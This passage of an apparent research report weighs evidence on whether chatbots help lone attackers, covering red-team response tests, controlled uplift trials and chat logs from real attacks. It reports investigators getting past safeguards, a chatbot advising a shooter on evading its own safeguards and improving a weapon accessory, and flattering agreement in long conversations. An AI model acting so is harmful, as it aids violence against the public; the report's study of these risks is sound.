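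There is a good argument for such a strict rule, since an attacker may need only one answer. But "three in five failed" does not mean that models answered three in five of the requests, and comparing it with July's figures can't show that chatbots had become more dangerous. The closest July figure is that 15 of 27 models (56%) gave at least one answer beyond the public baseline, but that test defined failure differently and covered a much smaller group.

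A pass mark also doesn't show how badly a model failed. The three in five that failed would include a model that gave one bad answer out of several hundred as well as one that answered everything. The score out of 100 would be more useful to a parent or school choosing a chatbot, and the content of the failures would be even more useful for estimating uplift.

### Government investigators with twelve hours

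Investigators at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, tried to get complete attack plans from four leading products (Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini), whereas the other testers had sent hundreds of short requests. They randomly assigned each product to a scenario involving either a home-made bomb or the electricity grid. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that the investigators got round the safeguards and had plans within 12 hours that the agency considered feasible.

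The GAO did more than most testers to check whether the answers were correct. Its investigators did their own research and surveillance and consulted the commander of a big-city bomb squad. They concluded that at least one product had given enough information to help someone build a very large device and avoid detection. Their conclusion is stronger evidence about technical content than a grader's impression that an answer looks detailed.

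The GAO test is weak evidence of how often such an outcome occurs. The investigators ran it once per product, which gave four results, two for each scenario, and the GAO did not disclose which product gave which result. Nobody can calculate a refusal rate or rank the products from these results. The test does show that such an outcome was possible in the spring of 2026. The companies told the GAO that they had since improved their models and safeguards.

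To measure uplift, the GAO would have needed a second team with the same 12 hours but only a search engine. A capable investigator can learn a great deal from the open web in that time. If the bomb squad commander had judged the second team's plans equally feasible, the chatbots would have added little. Muddled plans from that team would have been much stronger evidence of uplift than any count of refusals.

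Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the study, said that the same information could be deadly in the hands of a real terrorist. That may be true, but the investigators were professionals, and a beginner may not be able to carry out a plan that an expert recognises as workable.

### Tests of whole conversations

In *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*, Windeler and Rice identify three gaps in earlier work. First, tests of single questions miss a person who slowly talks himself into violence. Windeler and Rice note that safeguards can break down in long conversations, where sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user, is also more common. Second, existing tests dealt largely with the deliberate production of extremist content. Third, too few specialists in extremism had helped to design those tests.

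Rice works for the Christchurch Call Foundation, which grew out of the 2019 mosque shootings in New Zealand, and Windeler works for Digital Public Square. For their benchmark, they first write scenarios, based on open-source research, that resemble the messages a vulnerable person might send. An AI system then plays that person in a conversation with the chatbot. Finally, judges score the whole conversation against criteria that experts helped draw up. People who work directly with those leaving extremist movements check whether the simulated users are realistic, and the team compares AI judges' scores with human judges' scores.

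The conversations involve things like praising past attacks or presenting violence as an answer to a grievance, and they need not include any request for tactical information. Jankowicz (2026) writes in *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* that the team had tested 11 chatbots by November 2026 and that almost nobody else was measuring this risk.

Of all the response tests, this type comes closest to measuring the encouragement effect, and it shows the limits of response tests most clearly. The simulated user has no will for the chatbot to strengthen. Programmers can make it grow angrier when the chatbot agrees with it, but that anger reflects their theory of how people behave. Judges can establish that a chatbot endorsed a grievance, failed to challenge a justification for violence or never suggested talking to anyone, but they can't observe whether a real person would have been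 moved, bored or already convinced.

Simulated users also continue until the test ends, while many real users would stop after three messages and a few would return every night for months. Those few are the main concern, and no test of reasonable length reproduces their experience.

Still, a chatbot's behaviour over a whole conversation is worth knowing even without proof of its effect. If one product challenges a justification for violence nearly every time and another agrees with it by the tenth message, a developer has good reason to prefer the first, because the developer gives up very little by keeping a chatbot from telling an angry person that he is right to consider violence.

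### What developers publish

Developers could run better response tests than outsiders can, because they can compare a model with and without its safeguards, see which messages their filters stop, and ask each new version the same questions before release. They publish some safety results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model.

GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, compared how several system cards cover extremism. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 lists extremism as a category in its tests of disallowed content. Anthropic's cards for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 mention extremism as a scenario for red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke harmful behaviour. Google's card for Gemini 3.5 Flash contains no similar language. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic defines extremism in these documents.

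The missing definition matters especially for lone actors. "Extremism" might cover recruitment posts, praise for a banned group, instructions for an attack or all of these, and a model could reliably refuse some of them but not others. A teenager who plans to attack his school over a personal grievance may not count as an extremist, in which case a high score in the category would not measure how the model responds to him.

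Tech Against Terrorism also complains that government reviews of new models concentrate on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and treat terrorism as secondary. It wants developers to test for terrorist misuse as a separate category and offers them its list of misuses to test for. It would gain some influence if they accepted, which is a reason to read its results with some caution, but the proposal is sensible regardless.

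Useful published results would report tactical information separately from ideology, count hedged answers separately from refusals, and give figures for each kind of attack. They would also report how often the model refused harmless users, since a chatbot can refuse every dangerous question by refusing to discuss hunting, chemistry or the news at all.

### What an answer is worth

*Killer Apps* found assistance in about three-quarters of answers, and Tech Against Terrorism found usable uplift in about a third. The two tests used different models, questions and dates, and their graders looked for different things. A shop's address, for example, would count as assistance but should not count as usable uplift. Neither percentage measures how much more an attacker could do with a chatbot's help.

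In another version of the broken boiler example, the householder can choose between two chatbots. The first answers every question about where to buy parts, but she could have looked this up herself, so it adds nothing to her chance of fixing the boiler. The second refuses 80% of requests to diagnose the fault, but when it answers, it raises her chance of success from 10% to 30%. Averaged over all such requests, it adds 4 percentage points, so it helps her more than the first despite refusing far more often.

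A chatbot that is willing to answer therefore provides uplift only if its answer is correct, goes beyond what the person would otherwise have found, and deals with something that was holding him back.

A chatbot could also help an attacker without answering any request that looks harmful. Response tests count requests that a reasonable person would recognise as harmful, but much of the work in planning an attack looks ordinary. A chatbot could refuse every question about weapons and still help someone translate a page, organise his time or understand a basic idea in a textbook. It could also encourage him without giving any practical help. Even a refusal might help him, if it showed him that his plan looked suspicious and he became more careful about whom he told.

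These exceptions are probably minor for technical help with a bomb. Reliable refusals would prevent most of the help a chatbot could add there, at least for people who have no other chatbot to use. Refusal rates are therefore a fair measure of a company's safeguards, and a sudden drop in them is a good reason for alarm. To estimate uplift, researchers would also have to test whether beginners given the answers that graders marked as usable did any better than beginners with a search engine.

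## Controlled trials with human participants

In a human uplift trial, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without a chatbot and compare their results. They grade what the participants accomplish rather than what the chatbot writes.

By early December 2026, nobody appeared to have published a controlled trial with human participants for shootings, stabbings, vehicle attacks or simple bombings. The published studies of chatbots and those attacks tested the chatbots' responses. In July, a research manager at Moonshot, which works against online extremism, told DW that people were still discussing whether chatbots provide information a person couldn't otherwise get, and whether that makes a real difference.

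Nearly all the published trials on weapons concern biology. They are the best available guide to method, but their effect sizes may not apply to a lone attacker with a gun or a home-made bomb.

### How a trial isolates the chatbot's effect

People who choose to ask a chatbot about a broken boiler may be younger, more comfortable with technology or more desperate than those who use a search engine. If they fix more boilers, any of these differences could be the reason. Random assignment balances such differences between the two groups, including ones nobody thought to measure, so that any that remain are due to chance.

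In these trials, both groups can use the web, and one can also use a chatbot. The hard part is keeping the web-only group from using AI. In the largest laboratory trial, described below, researchers blocked chatbots and AI-written search summaries on participants' devices and on the network, but 4 of the 76 people in the web-only group still reported occasional AI use. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists such contamination among the main threats to a trial, along with companies updating a model partway through. The models available in the laboratory trial also changed, as participants gained access to two newly released ones during the last weeks.

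Graders should not know which group produced the work, since a grader who expects chatbots to help may score chatbot users' work too generously. The wording of a plan can reveal that its writer used a chatbot, so Gupta and colleagues had staff remove phrases such as "the LLM told me" before experts saw the plans. Participants always know whether they have a chatbot, which may affect how hard they try.

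Researchers should also choose the main outcome in advance, because a team that chooses it afterwards can pick one that looks significant only by chance. If a chatbot has no effect and a study tests 20 independent outcomes at the usual 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant.

### The trials of 2024

The early trials, two of which Gupta and colleagues summarise, found little evidence that language models helped participants. RAND asked 15 small teams to plan a biological attack, some using only the internet and others also using a language model from the summer of 2023. It found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 100 people, half of them experts and half students. It found at most a mild uplift, which was no longer significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

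Meta ran a similar exercise for its Llama 3 models. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), teams of two had six hours to write a fictitious plan for a chemical or biological attack, and experts found that the models gave no significant uplift over web access.

These results now have mainly historical value. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) treats the company's later trials as an update to the 2023 experiment because the models had improved so much in between. The RAND study could also have missed a substantial effect because it had only 15 teams.

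### Anthropic's planning trials

In May 2025 Anthropic published a trial of its Claude 4 models. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the others also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of steps.

The internet group scored 25% on average, the group with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and the group with the more capable Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic reported these as uplifts of 1.70 and 2.53 times. Yet every participant, with or without Claude, made at least one error that the graders classed as a critical failure, so a plan could score much higher and still not work.

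Anthropic had set thresholds for interpreting the result. A ratio of up to 2.8 would mean the risk was acceptable, while a ratio of at least 5, or a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, would mean significant additional risk. But when the control group scores 25%, even a perfect score gives a ratio of only 4 and a difference of 0.75. If raw uplift means the difference between the scores, no model could have reached the upper threshold. Anthropic judged the Opus 4 result close enough to the lower threshold that it couldn't rule out dangerous uplift, and released the model with stricter protections.

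Anthropic included two more uplift trials in its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview. *RSP Evaluations*, a set of outside notes on that report, gives some results for one, a virology exercise. Average scores ranged from 0.27 in the control group to 0.68 in the best-performing group. People using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for people using the older Opus 4.6. Newer models therefore seem to help people make fewer errors in written plans, though the average plan still had several.

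Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists a comparable published trial for only one of seven AI companies, Anthropic. It lists none for OpenAI or Meta, presumably because it left out their 2024 studies of older models.

### A fourfold gain on written and coding tasks

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) reported the largest gain, in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They gave 57 people with little biology experience difficult questions and computer-based problems, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. People with chatbots were "4.16 times more accurate" than people with only the internet.

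That figure is a ratio of odds. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, which is closer to three and a half times. This is still a large gain, and the novices with chatbots beat experts working without AI on three of the four question sets where both were tested. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question.

The design was weaker than you would expect from the headline. Ten people without a science background did the written and multiple-choice tasks, and the researchers alternated them between working with and without chatbots in a fixed order. Comparing each person with themselves controls for differences in ability, but the assignment wasn't random. The written results rest on only these ten people, however many questions they answered. The other 47 participants, who had science backgrounds and could program, typically did one coding or design task each, either with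 or without chatbots. Some participants already had experience testing language models.

On one of the eight sets of tasks, the chatbot group did no better than the web group (53% against 58%). The researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper for that set. They suggest that this removed much of the chatbots' advantage, because participants had to read information rather than search for it. The explanation is tentative because the researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help. If it is right, a lone attacker who already has a good manual would gain less from a chatbot than an attacker who is still looking for one.

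Having a chatbot also made people more confident, but their confidence was much higher than their accuracy. When they were completely certain of an answer, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with 35% for the web group. In a real attempt at something dangerous, a confident mistake could injure the person making it or end the attempt.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

A much more rigorous trial found no gain on its main outcome. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and attempted five tasks that together model making a virus, using a harmless one. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use.

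An independent statistician assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Two staff members who had no part in the grading collected the samples and mixed the two groups' work together before it reached the graders. Before the trial began, the researchers registered completion of the three core tasks as the main outcome.

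Five people in the internet group managed it (6.6%), and four in the chatbot group (5.2%). The difference is well within chance.

Other results favoured the chatbot group more. In growing cells, the task where most people succeeded, 68.8% of the chatbot group passed against 55.3% of the internet group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers also divided the later tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the chatbot group than of the internet group reached each of 21 steps. A statistical model that pooled all five tasks estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

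The cell-growing result shows why researchers have to define the main outcome, including whom it counts, before the trial. The difference between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance among everyone who started, but was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session. A team that could choose afterwards could have announced that chatbots improve laboratory skills. Hong and colleagues kept everyone in their main analysis, which is safer because the people who stay to the end may differ between the groups in ways that random assignment no longer balances.

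The researchers lowered the passing standard for one task after the laboratory work had finished. They did this before learning who was in which group, so they couldn't have picked a standard that favoured either group.

### Why written and hands-on tasks gave different answers

The two 2026 studies used models from about the same period, and chance alone probably does not explain the gap between their results. The laboratory trial's margin of error on its main outcome ran from a large loss to a 2.6-fold gain, so the trial could easily have missed a doubling, but probably not a 3.5-fold gain.

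Part of the explanation is that laboratory participants have to carry out a correct answer, not just write it down. That takes tacit knowledge, and both groups in the laboratory rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, perhaps because a video can show what a healthy dish of cells looks like. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a simpler version of the problem in an earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where a chatbot with vision and voice features kept telling volunteers to press a red button on machines that didn't have one.

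But the chatbots in the laboratory trial also gave bad advice on matters that needed no manual skill. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) describes a reanalysis by RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio of one task that began with a choice of materials and method, which people could make at a desk. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the chatbot group as requesting the right materials. Only 12 of them succeeded, which suggested that most had failed at the manual work. But the participants' notebooks showed that many had also requested wrong materials, and then used those. Only 29 people had tried a combination that could have worked, so the success rate at the hands-on stage was up to 41%, not 21%.

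The 41% may be inflated, since people who chose correctly were perhaps more capable in general. Even so, the reanalysis weakens the view that missing hands-on skill explains the whole result. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and answer badly worded questions better. Repeating the trial today might show a larger effect, but nobody has yet done so on that scale.

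Participants also got less out of the models than they could have. In the laboratory, 40% of the chatbot group never uploaded a picture of their work, and people who used the chatbots more did no better than those who used them less. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, chatbots working alone often outperformed the novices who were using them.

The choice of measure also affects the results. A written test gives credit for each correct answer, but the laboratory trial's main outcome counted only participants who finished three difficult tasks. When partial progress was counted, the laboratory results were somewhat closer to the written ones.

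For a lone attacker, building a device resembles the laboratory work more than the written tasks, which are closer to choosing a plan. The laboratory results are therefore the better guide to home-made bombs, where information seemed most likely to matter. They are a poor guide to shootings, because someone who already has a gun and knows how to use it has little to build.

### The threshold exceedance framework

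Companies and researchers had been setting different tests for what counts as a worrying gain. In 2026, Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, tried to standardise these tests with "threshold exceedance criteria". The criteria specify who may take part, which weapons and stages of an attack the exercise covers, and how large a gain must be to count as worrying.

They applied the criteria to an unreleased model, using 527 participants who each worked on one kind of weapon. They measured help with writing a plan from nothing (*generative uplift*) separately from help with improving an existing one (*revisionist uplift*).

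A gain counted as material only if it passed the framework's tests of significance and size for both kinds of help. Each plan's scores were based on four to six ratings from experts on the science and experts on terrorist operations, who did not know whether the writer had used the model.

| Weapon type | Material uplift? | Model-assisted plans with instruction rated expert-level |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No, though some operational scores rose after revision | 69% |
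| Biological | No | 19% |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% |
| Nuclear | No | 26% |

Experts rated the model's instruction about equally well in the chemical and radiological exercises, but only one of the two showed material uplift. A model can explain a subject at an expert's level without making its users' plans much better than those of people with a search engine. This gap between answers and uplift also weakens response tests.

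The split between the two kinds of help would also suit studies of lone attackers, because some attackers have no idea how to start and others have a poor plan that a good critic could repair. The rule that both must show a gain is less suitable, since a chatbot that greatly improved bad plans but did not help start one would fall short of material uplift, even though it could endanger the public. Reporting the two results separately avoids this problem.

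"No material uplift" is also compatible with moderate gains that the researchers failed to detect. Each group had only about 35 to 50 people, and the researchers made the significance test stricter because they compared many scores.

The exercise simulated lone attackers more closely than most. In three of the four scenarios, participants played a lone "incel" attacker with $7,500 to spend, after reading about the attacker's life and path to violence. But nobody carried out any part of a plan, and the experts rated each stage assuming that all the earlier stages had succeeded, so their ratings are informed guesses. Amazon says it retrained the model and tightened its filters before release, and that in a retest the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

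### How many people a trial needs

Suppose 20% of people succeed at a task with web search and 30% would succeed with a chatbot as well. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting such a difference, which they call 80% power, while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference. A standard approximation gives the number needed in each group:

*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²*

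Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the two success rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% false-alarm risk, and 0.84 corresponds to the 80% power. The result is 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.21) ÷ 0.01, or about 290 people per group and 580 in all.

| Success with web search | Success with a chatbot as well | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | About 80 |
| 20% | 30% | About 290 |
| 20% | 25% | About 1,090 |
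| 10% | 14% | About 1,030 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many people. With 50 people per group, a trial would detect a rise from 20% to 30% only about one time in five. The result would usually be "no significant uplift" whether or not the chatbot caused such a rise.

Contamination would increase the number of participants needed. If a fifth of the web-only group secretly used a chatbot, its success rate would rise to 22%, and the trial would need about 470 people per group instead of 290. *Principles and Guidelines* also recommends a stricter false-alarm rate of 0.5% for new claims, which on its own would raise the requirement from 290 people per group to about 490.

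Hong and colleagues did this kind of calculation before their trial, but the tasks were harder than they expected. They predicted that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the chatbot group would finish the core tasks, a difference that about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect. Because hardly anyone in either group finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They reported the null result honestly and documented it well, but it can't rule out a modest benefit from the chatbot.

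The smallest trials can mislead in either direction. In the Los Alamos pilot, three of the five people with a chatbot completed the task on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without. This threefold difference could be due to chance. If the same four people would have succeeded with or without a chatbot, random assignment would still have put at least three of them in the chatbot group about 26% of the time.

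The Los Alamos researchers conclude that uplift studies shouldn't aim for statistical significance, because people vary too much and the outcomes are too hard to measure. They prefer to record in detail where people get stuck and how the chatbot helps or hinders them. Such records are valuable, and the SecureBio and RAND reanalysis depended on them. But a government can't use them to determine whether a chatbot adds one success in a hundred or one in ten, and much of the dispute about lone attackers is over that question.

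Scoring quality on a scale requires fewer people than counting successes. About 63 per group are enough to detect a difference of half a standard deviation, the usual measure of how far scores spread around their average. This is partly why planning trials can find clear effects with small groups. But using the scale makes sense only if a better score means a better chance of success. It may not, since Anthropic's participants had higher scores but still had critical failures.

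Trials with enough people are feasible when the task is harmless. OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* describes a randomised experiment from August 2026 in which more than 1,000 students worked on a realistic assignment, and access to ChatGPT improved their work. Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 2,379 students in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* and found that access to an AI tutor lowered grades. Given these opposite results, researchers should not assume in advance that a chatbot helps.

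### Harmless stand-in tasks

Researchers can't ask volunteers to build a bomb, but they can use harmless tasks instead. The laboratory trial used a harmless virus, and the Los Alamos pilot had people make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. In a study of lone attackers, volunteers might look for a hidden fault in an unfamiliar appliance as a test of practical skill. To test planning, they could organise a charity event in a town they don't know, with a small budget and some of the necessary information missing. Both tasks require a beginner to combine sources, adapt a plan and recover from mistakes.

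The Los Alamos researchers propose five requirements for a good task. In order of importance, it should be safe even when people do it wrong, hard enough to reveal differences between the groups, similar to what the kind of attacker being studied would have to do, divisible into stages, and possible to score without an observer's opinion.

The difficulty of the task is the hardest part of a trial to get right. The Los Alamos team's task was too easy, as was the one in a 2024 laboratory pilot by Anthropic, in which all eight participants did surprisingly well and the company saw no sign of uplift. The Los Alamos team would like a task that almost nobody can finish without AI. But a task can also be too hard, as in the later laboratory trial, where almost nobody finished with or without AI. A pilot with a few dozen people could identify a task that perhaps a fifth of participants can complete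 using only the web. Dividing the task into separate stages also helps, because someone who fails the first can still attempt the second.

A stand-in task must also require the same skills as the real one, and looking realistic is only weak evidence that it does. One check would be to give the stand-in to people known to be good at the real task, such as bomb disposal technicians or military planners. If they did no better than anyone else, the stand-in would be measuring different skills.

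Knife and vehicle attacks may involve nothing worth simulating. The main obstacle is nerve, which a trial of how well people organise a charity event would not measure.

### Recruits are not attackers

The volunteers in these trials were students, paid contractors and laboratory staff. They had no grievance, weren't in crisis and risked nothing by asking for help. This could bias the results in either direction. A man obsessed with revenge may put in hours that no paid participant would, and so get more from a chatbot. He may also be sleepless and agitated, ask muddled questions and ignore good advice, and so get less from it. His agitation will matter less if newer models cope better with muddled questions.

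Asking volunteers to imagine an attacker's life, as Gupta and colleagues did, may affect what they choose to write, but it can't reproduce desperation or fear of arrest. Researchers can at least recruit volunteers who more closely resemble known attackers in age, education and experience with chatbots, but they should not try to distress them.

Attackers also have different amounts of time. Meta's planning trial lasted six hours and Anthropic's up to two days. Mass shooters whose planning time researchers could establish took about ten months on average, and some acted on the day they decided. A short trial favours the chatbot, because people using a search engine might have made the same progress a week later. Measuring progress at several times would show whether people with a chatbot get further or only get there sooner. The answer could differ by attacker, since someone acting on impulse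 may attack before a search engine would have helped them as much.

### Models with and without safeguards

Anthropic's planning trial used a model without safeguards, and the laboratory trial switched off the companies' safety filters. Zhang and colleagues left the safeguards on, yet 89.6% of the people using chatbots gave no sign of trouble with the safeguards. The researchers conclude that the safeguards hardly hindered dangerous use. However, the evidence would be stronger if these participants had explicitly reported no difficulty, and they were answering test questions, not openly planning harm.

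A trial without safeguards estimates the most a model could help an attacker, which is relevant to models that people can download and alter. A trial with safeguards estimates how much help an ordinary user would get from the product on sale.

A trial that uses a harmless stand-in task, such as repairing an appliance, measures roughly how much a chatbot helps when it doesn't refuse. This holds even for an ordinary consumer chatbot, because its safeguards don't block questions about appliance repair. The result would overstate the help available to an attacker whose questions the chatbot refuses. Researchers could run a separate test to see how often it refuses, but multiplying the two results would give only a rough estimate, since people who meet a refusal may rephrase the question, switch to another product or give up.

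### Ethics review and secret results

Both laboratory studies went through formal ethics review, and the participants gave informed consent. The Los Alamos researchers recommend such review even where the law doesn't require it. For the larger trial, an advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security also assessed whether publishing the results would be dangerous, and approved publication. Two of the trial's funders, including the Frontier Model Forum, each had a representative on that board. Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over the trial's design. Even so, a board without the funders' representatives would have been better placed to approve publishing a result that embarrassed the industry.

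Written exercises about conventional attacks could produce hundreds of workable plans that would be dangerous if stolen. A novice's plan for a biological weapon is close to useless to most people who might steal it, but a workable plan for an attack on a crowd takes far less skill to carry out. Participants might also be harmed by spending two days inside a killer's point of view, and a very large study could by chance recruit someone who was already considering violence. These are strong reasons to prefer stand-ins, even if they are less realistic.

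Secrecy makes the results harder to check. Anthropic withholds some of its thresholds and results on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons from the public and shares its full assessment with outside testers. Withholding technical content is defensible, but outsiders can't tell whether the published trials are typical of all the trials a company has run. Registering each trial publicly before it starts, listing the main outcome to be measured and the number of participants, would reveal nothing useful to an attacker and would make it much harder to leave an unwelcome result unpublished.

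## What chat records from real attacks and plots can prove

Criminal cases provide evidence about real attackers rather than trial volunteers. Since January 2025, police, reporters and lawyers have obtained records of what several attackers asked chatbots, when they asked and what the chatbots answered. No record can show what the attacker would have done without a chatbot, because each attack happened only once.

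A chat log can still rule out some explanations. If a man bought a gun in March and first used a chatbot in April, the chatbot did not prompt the purchase.

### Las Vegas and Finland

On 1 January 2025, a US Army special forces soldier set off an explosion in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. He was the only person who died. The American magazine Mother Jones reports that he had used ChatGPT for feedback on explosives and on avoiding surveillance. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given him information "already publicly available on the internet" and had warned him against harmful or illegal activities.

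There is no serious dispute that he asked these questions, but it is much less clear what he gained from the answers, since he already had years of military training. A federal official said soon afterwards that the device was less sophisticated than his experience would suggest. A large uplift therefore seems unlikely, though he might have done even worse without the chatbot.

In May 2025, a teenage boy in Finland stabbed three 14-year-old girls at his school. He had used ChatGPT for nearly four months to prepare, according to a CNN report based on court documents and cited by Mother Jones. Finnish authorities said he made hundreds of queries, including some about stabbing, hiding evidence and past mass killings.

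The number of queries shows that the attacker was preoccupied for a long time, but it shows little about how much the chatbot helped him. A knife attack takes hardly any technical knowledge. If a practical answer did help him, it may have been one about concealment, because many plots end when they are discovered. The published accounts don't establish whether he followed any of the answers, or what he read elsewhere in those four months.

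### Florida State University

On 17 April 2025, a gunman killed Tiru Chabba and Robert Morales at Florida State University and wounded six other people. The accused, a student named Phoenix Ikner, has pleaded not guilty, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1487*.

He exchanged more than 200 messages with ChatGPT, according to court documents described in Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's Really Weird Week Just Got Even Worse* (2026). He asked about different kinds of firearms, how the country would react to a shooting at the university, and when the student union was busiest. The Tallahassee television station WCTV, which obtained the conversations from a state's attorney's office, found that he had also written about suicidal thoughts and asked what happens to school shooters in court. According to PBS, authorities say ChatGPT also told him what draws media attention to an attack.

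His last question was how to operate a shotgun. ChatGPT answered and offered to adapt the answer if he had a different shotgun model. WCTV compared the log with the police timeline and found that the first victim was shot less than three minutes after that answer.

In no other published case did a chatbot's answer come so close to an attack. But the timing shows that he had decided to attack, chosen the place and brought the guns before he asked this question. The earlier messages are more relevant to how he reached that point.

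He had plenty of other sources of information. He studied on the campus, so he could have seen when the union was busy. His stepmother was a sheriff's deputy, and the local sheriff said shortly after the shooting that the gunman had taken part in several of the office's training programmes. Police believed he had shot the victims with his stepmother's old service handgun.

OpenAI's claim that the answers were public facts fits the logs reasonably well. Its claim that ChatGPT encouraged nothing illegal is harder to judge, because a chatbot can encourage someone without explicitly telling him to attack. When a user who has mentioned suicide asks a run of questions about school shootings, answering in a helpful tone might make an attack seem more normal to him, or it might have no effect.

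### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five pupils and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account in June 2025 for breaking its rules, but she opened another.

Most of what the public knows about the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations with ChatGPT comes from two Mother Jones articles from autumn 2026. The September article reports that ChatGPT discussed mass violence with her for months and advised her on getting round its own safeguards. The November article reports that it praised a homemade gun accessory she had named after herself, and later suggested improvements. *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (The Canadian Press, 2026) summarises both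 articles. *OpenAI Tried to Hide ChatGPT Giving Extremely Specific Advice* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) says the September article also shows ChatGPT giving tactical advice about shooting people.

These reports deserve considerable weight, but they are not a full record. The Canadian Press' *'Horrifying': Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats* (2026) points out that the September article does not disclose its sources, and the November one relies on several unnamed people. The magazine also discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright. However, OpenAI argues in its later filings that the plaintiffs quoted the logs selectively, not that anyone invented them.

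In one of those filings, unsealed in early December, OpenAI states that ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and urged her to seek professional help more than 500 times, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026). These figures show that the safeguards often worked, but not how often they failed. Refusing 1,800 dangerous requests would be a good record if she made 2,000 but a poor one if she made 10,000. Even if ChatGPT refused most of them, one of the answers it did give might have contained the information she needed.

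The two sides also disagree about an update to ChatGPT in the autumn of 2025. The plaintiffs say the update made it easier for her to get violent content. OpenAI responds that after several replies steering her towards safety, she complained that the new version was bad and said she would use other AI tools instead. OpenAI says her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. If so, ChatGPT probably gave her little help in the last months before the attack, although she could have remembered or saved earlier answers. She may also have switched to another chatbot, whose answers would not appear in OpenAI's logs.

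Mother Jones describes many other influences, including suicidal thoughts, involuntary hospital treatment, drug abuse and heavy use of violent and extremist material online. Police had taken guns from the home and later returned them, though she used different guns in the attack. A person with this history might have attacked without ever using a chatbot, but the same history might also have made her unusually easy to influence.

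| Case | Documented | Alleged or disputed | Other sources and experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas | Questions about explosives and surveillance | Whether the answers improved the device | Military training |
| Florida State University | More than 200 messages, the last just before the shooting | Whether ChatGPT encouraged him | Knowledge of the campus, and access to guns and training |
| Finland | Hundreds of queries over nearly four months | Whether he used any of the answers | Little published |
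| Tumbler Ridge | Months of conversations about violence, with refusals and some answers | How much ChatGPT helped or encouraged her | Violent and extremist material online, and possibly other chatbots |

### Two causal claims in the lawsuits

By late September 2026, OpenAI faced 37 lawsuits from families affected by the Tumbler Ridge shooting and another from the province, according to Harrison Dupré. The suits make two claims about cause. One is that ChatGPT induced the attack, according to a newspaper report quoted by the plaintiffs' law firm, Edelson (2026). The other is that OpenAI could have prevented it by telling the police about the messages, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026).

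A court testing the claim about inducement would have to consider what the same young woman would have done without ChatGPT. For the claim about a warning, it would consider what would have happened if she had still used ChatGPT but someone had called the police. Either claim could be true without the other. A chatbot that contributed nothing to an attack could still have held a record that would have let police stop the attack, so evidence that a warning would have saved lives is not evidence of uplift.

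OpenAI's published arguments are mostly about legal duty. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, it denies having a psychotherapist's special duty when a patient threatens an identifiable person. IT之家 observes that denying this duty is not the same as denying what the chatbot wrote. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that, in a Florida case, the company argues that it could not have known what the gunman was planning and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting.

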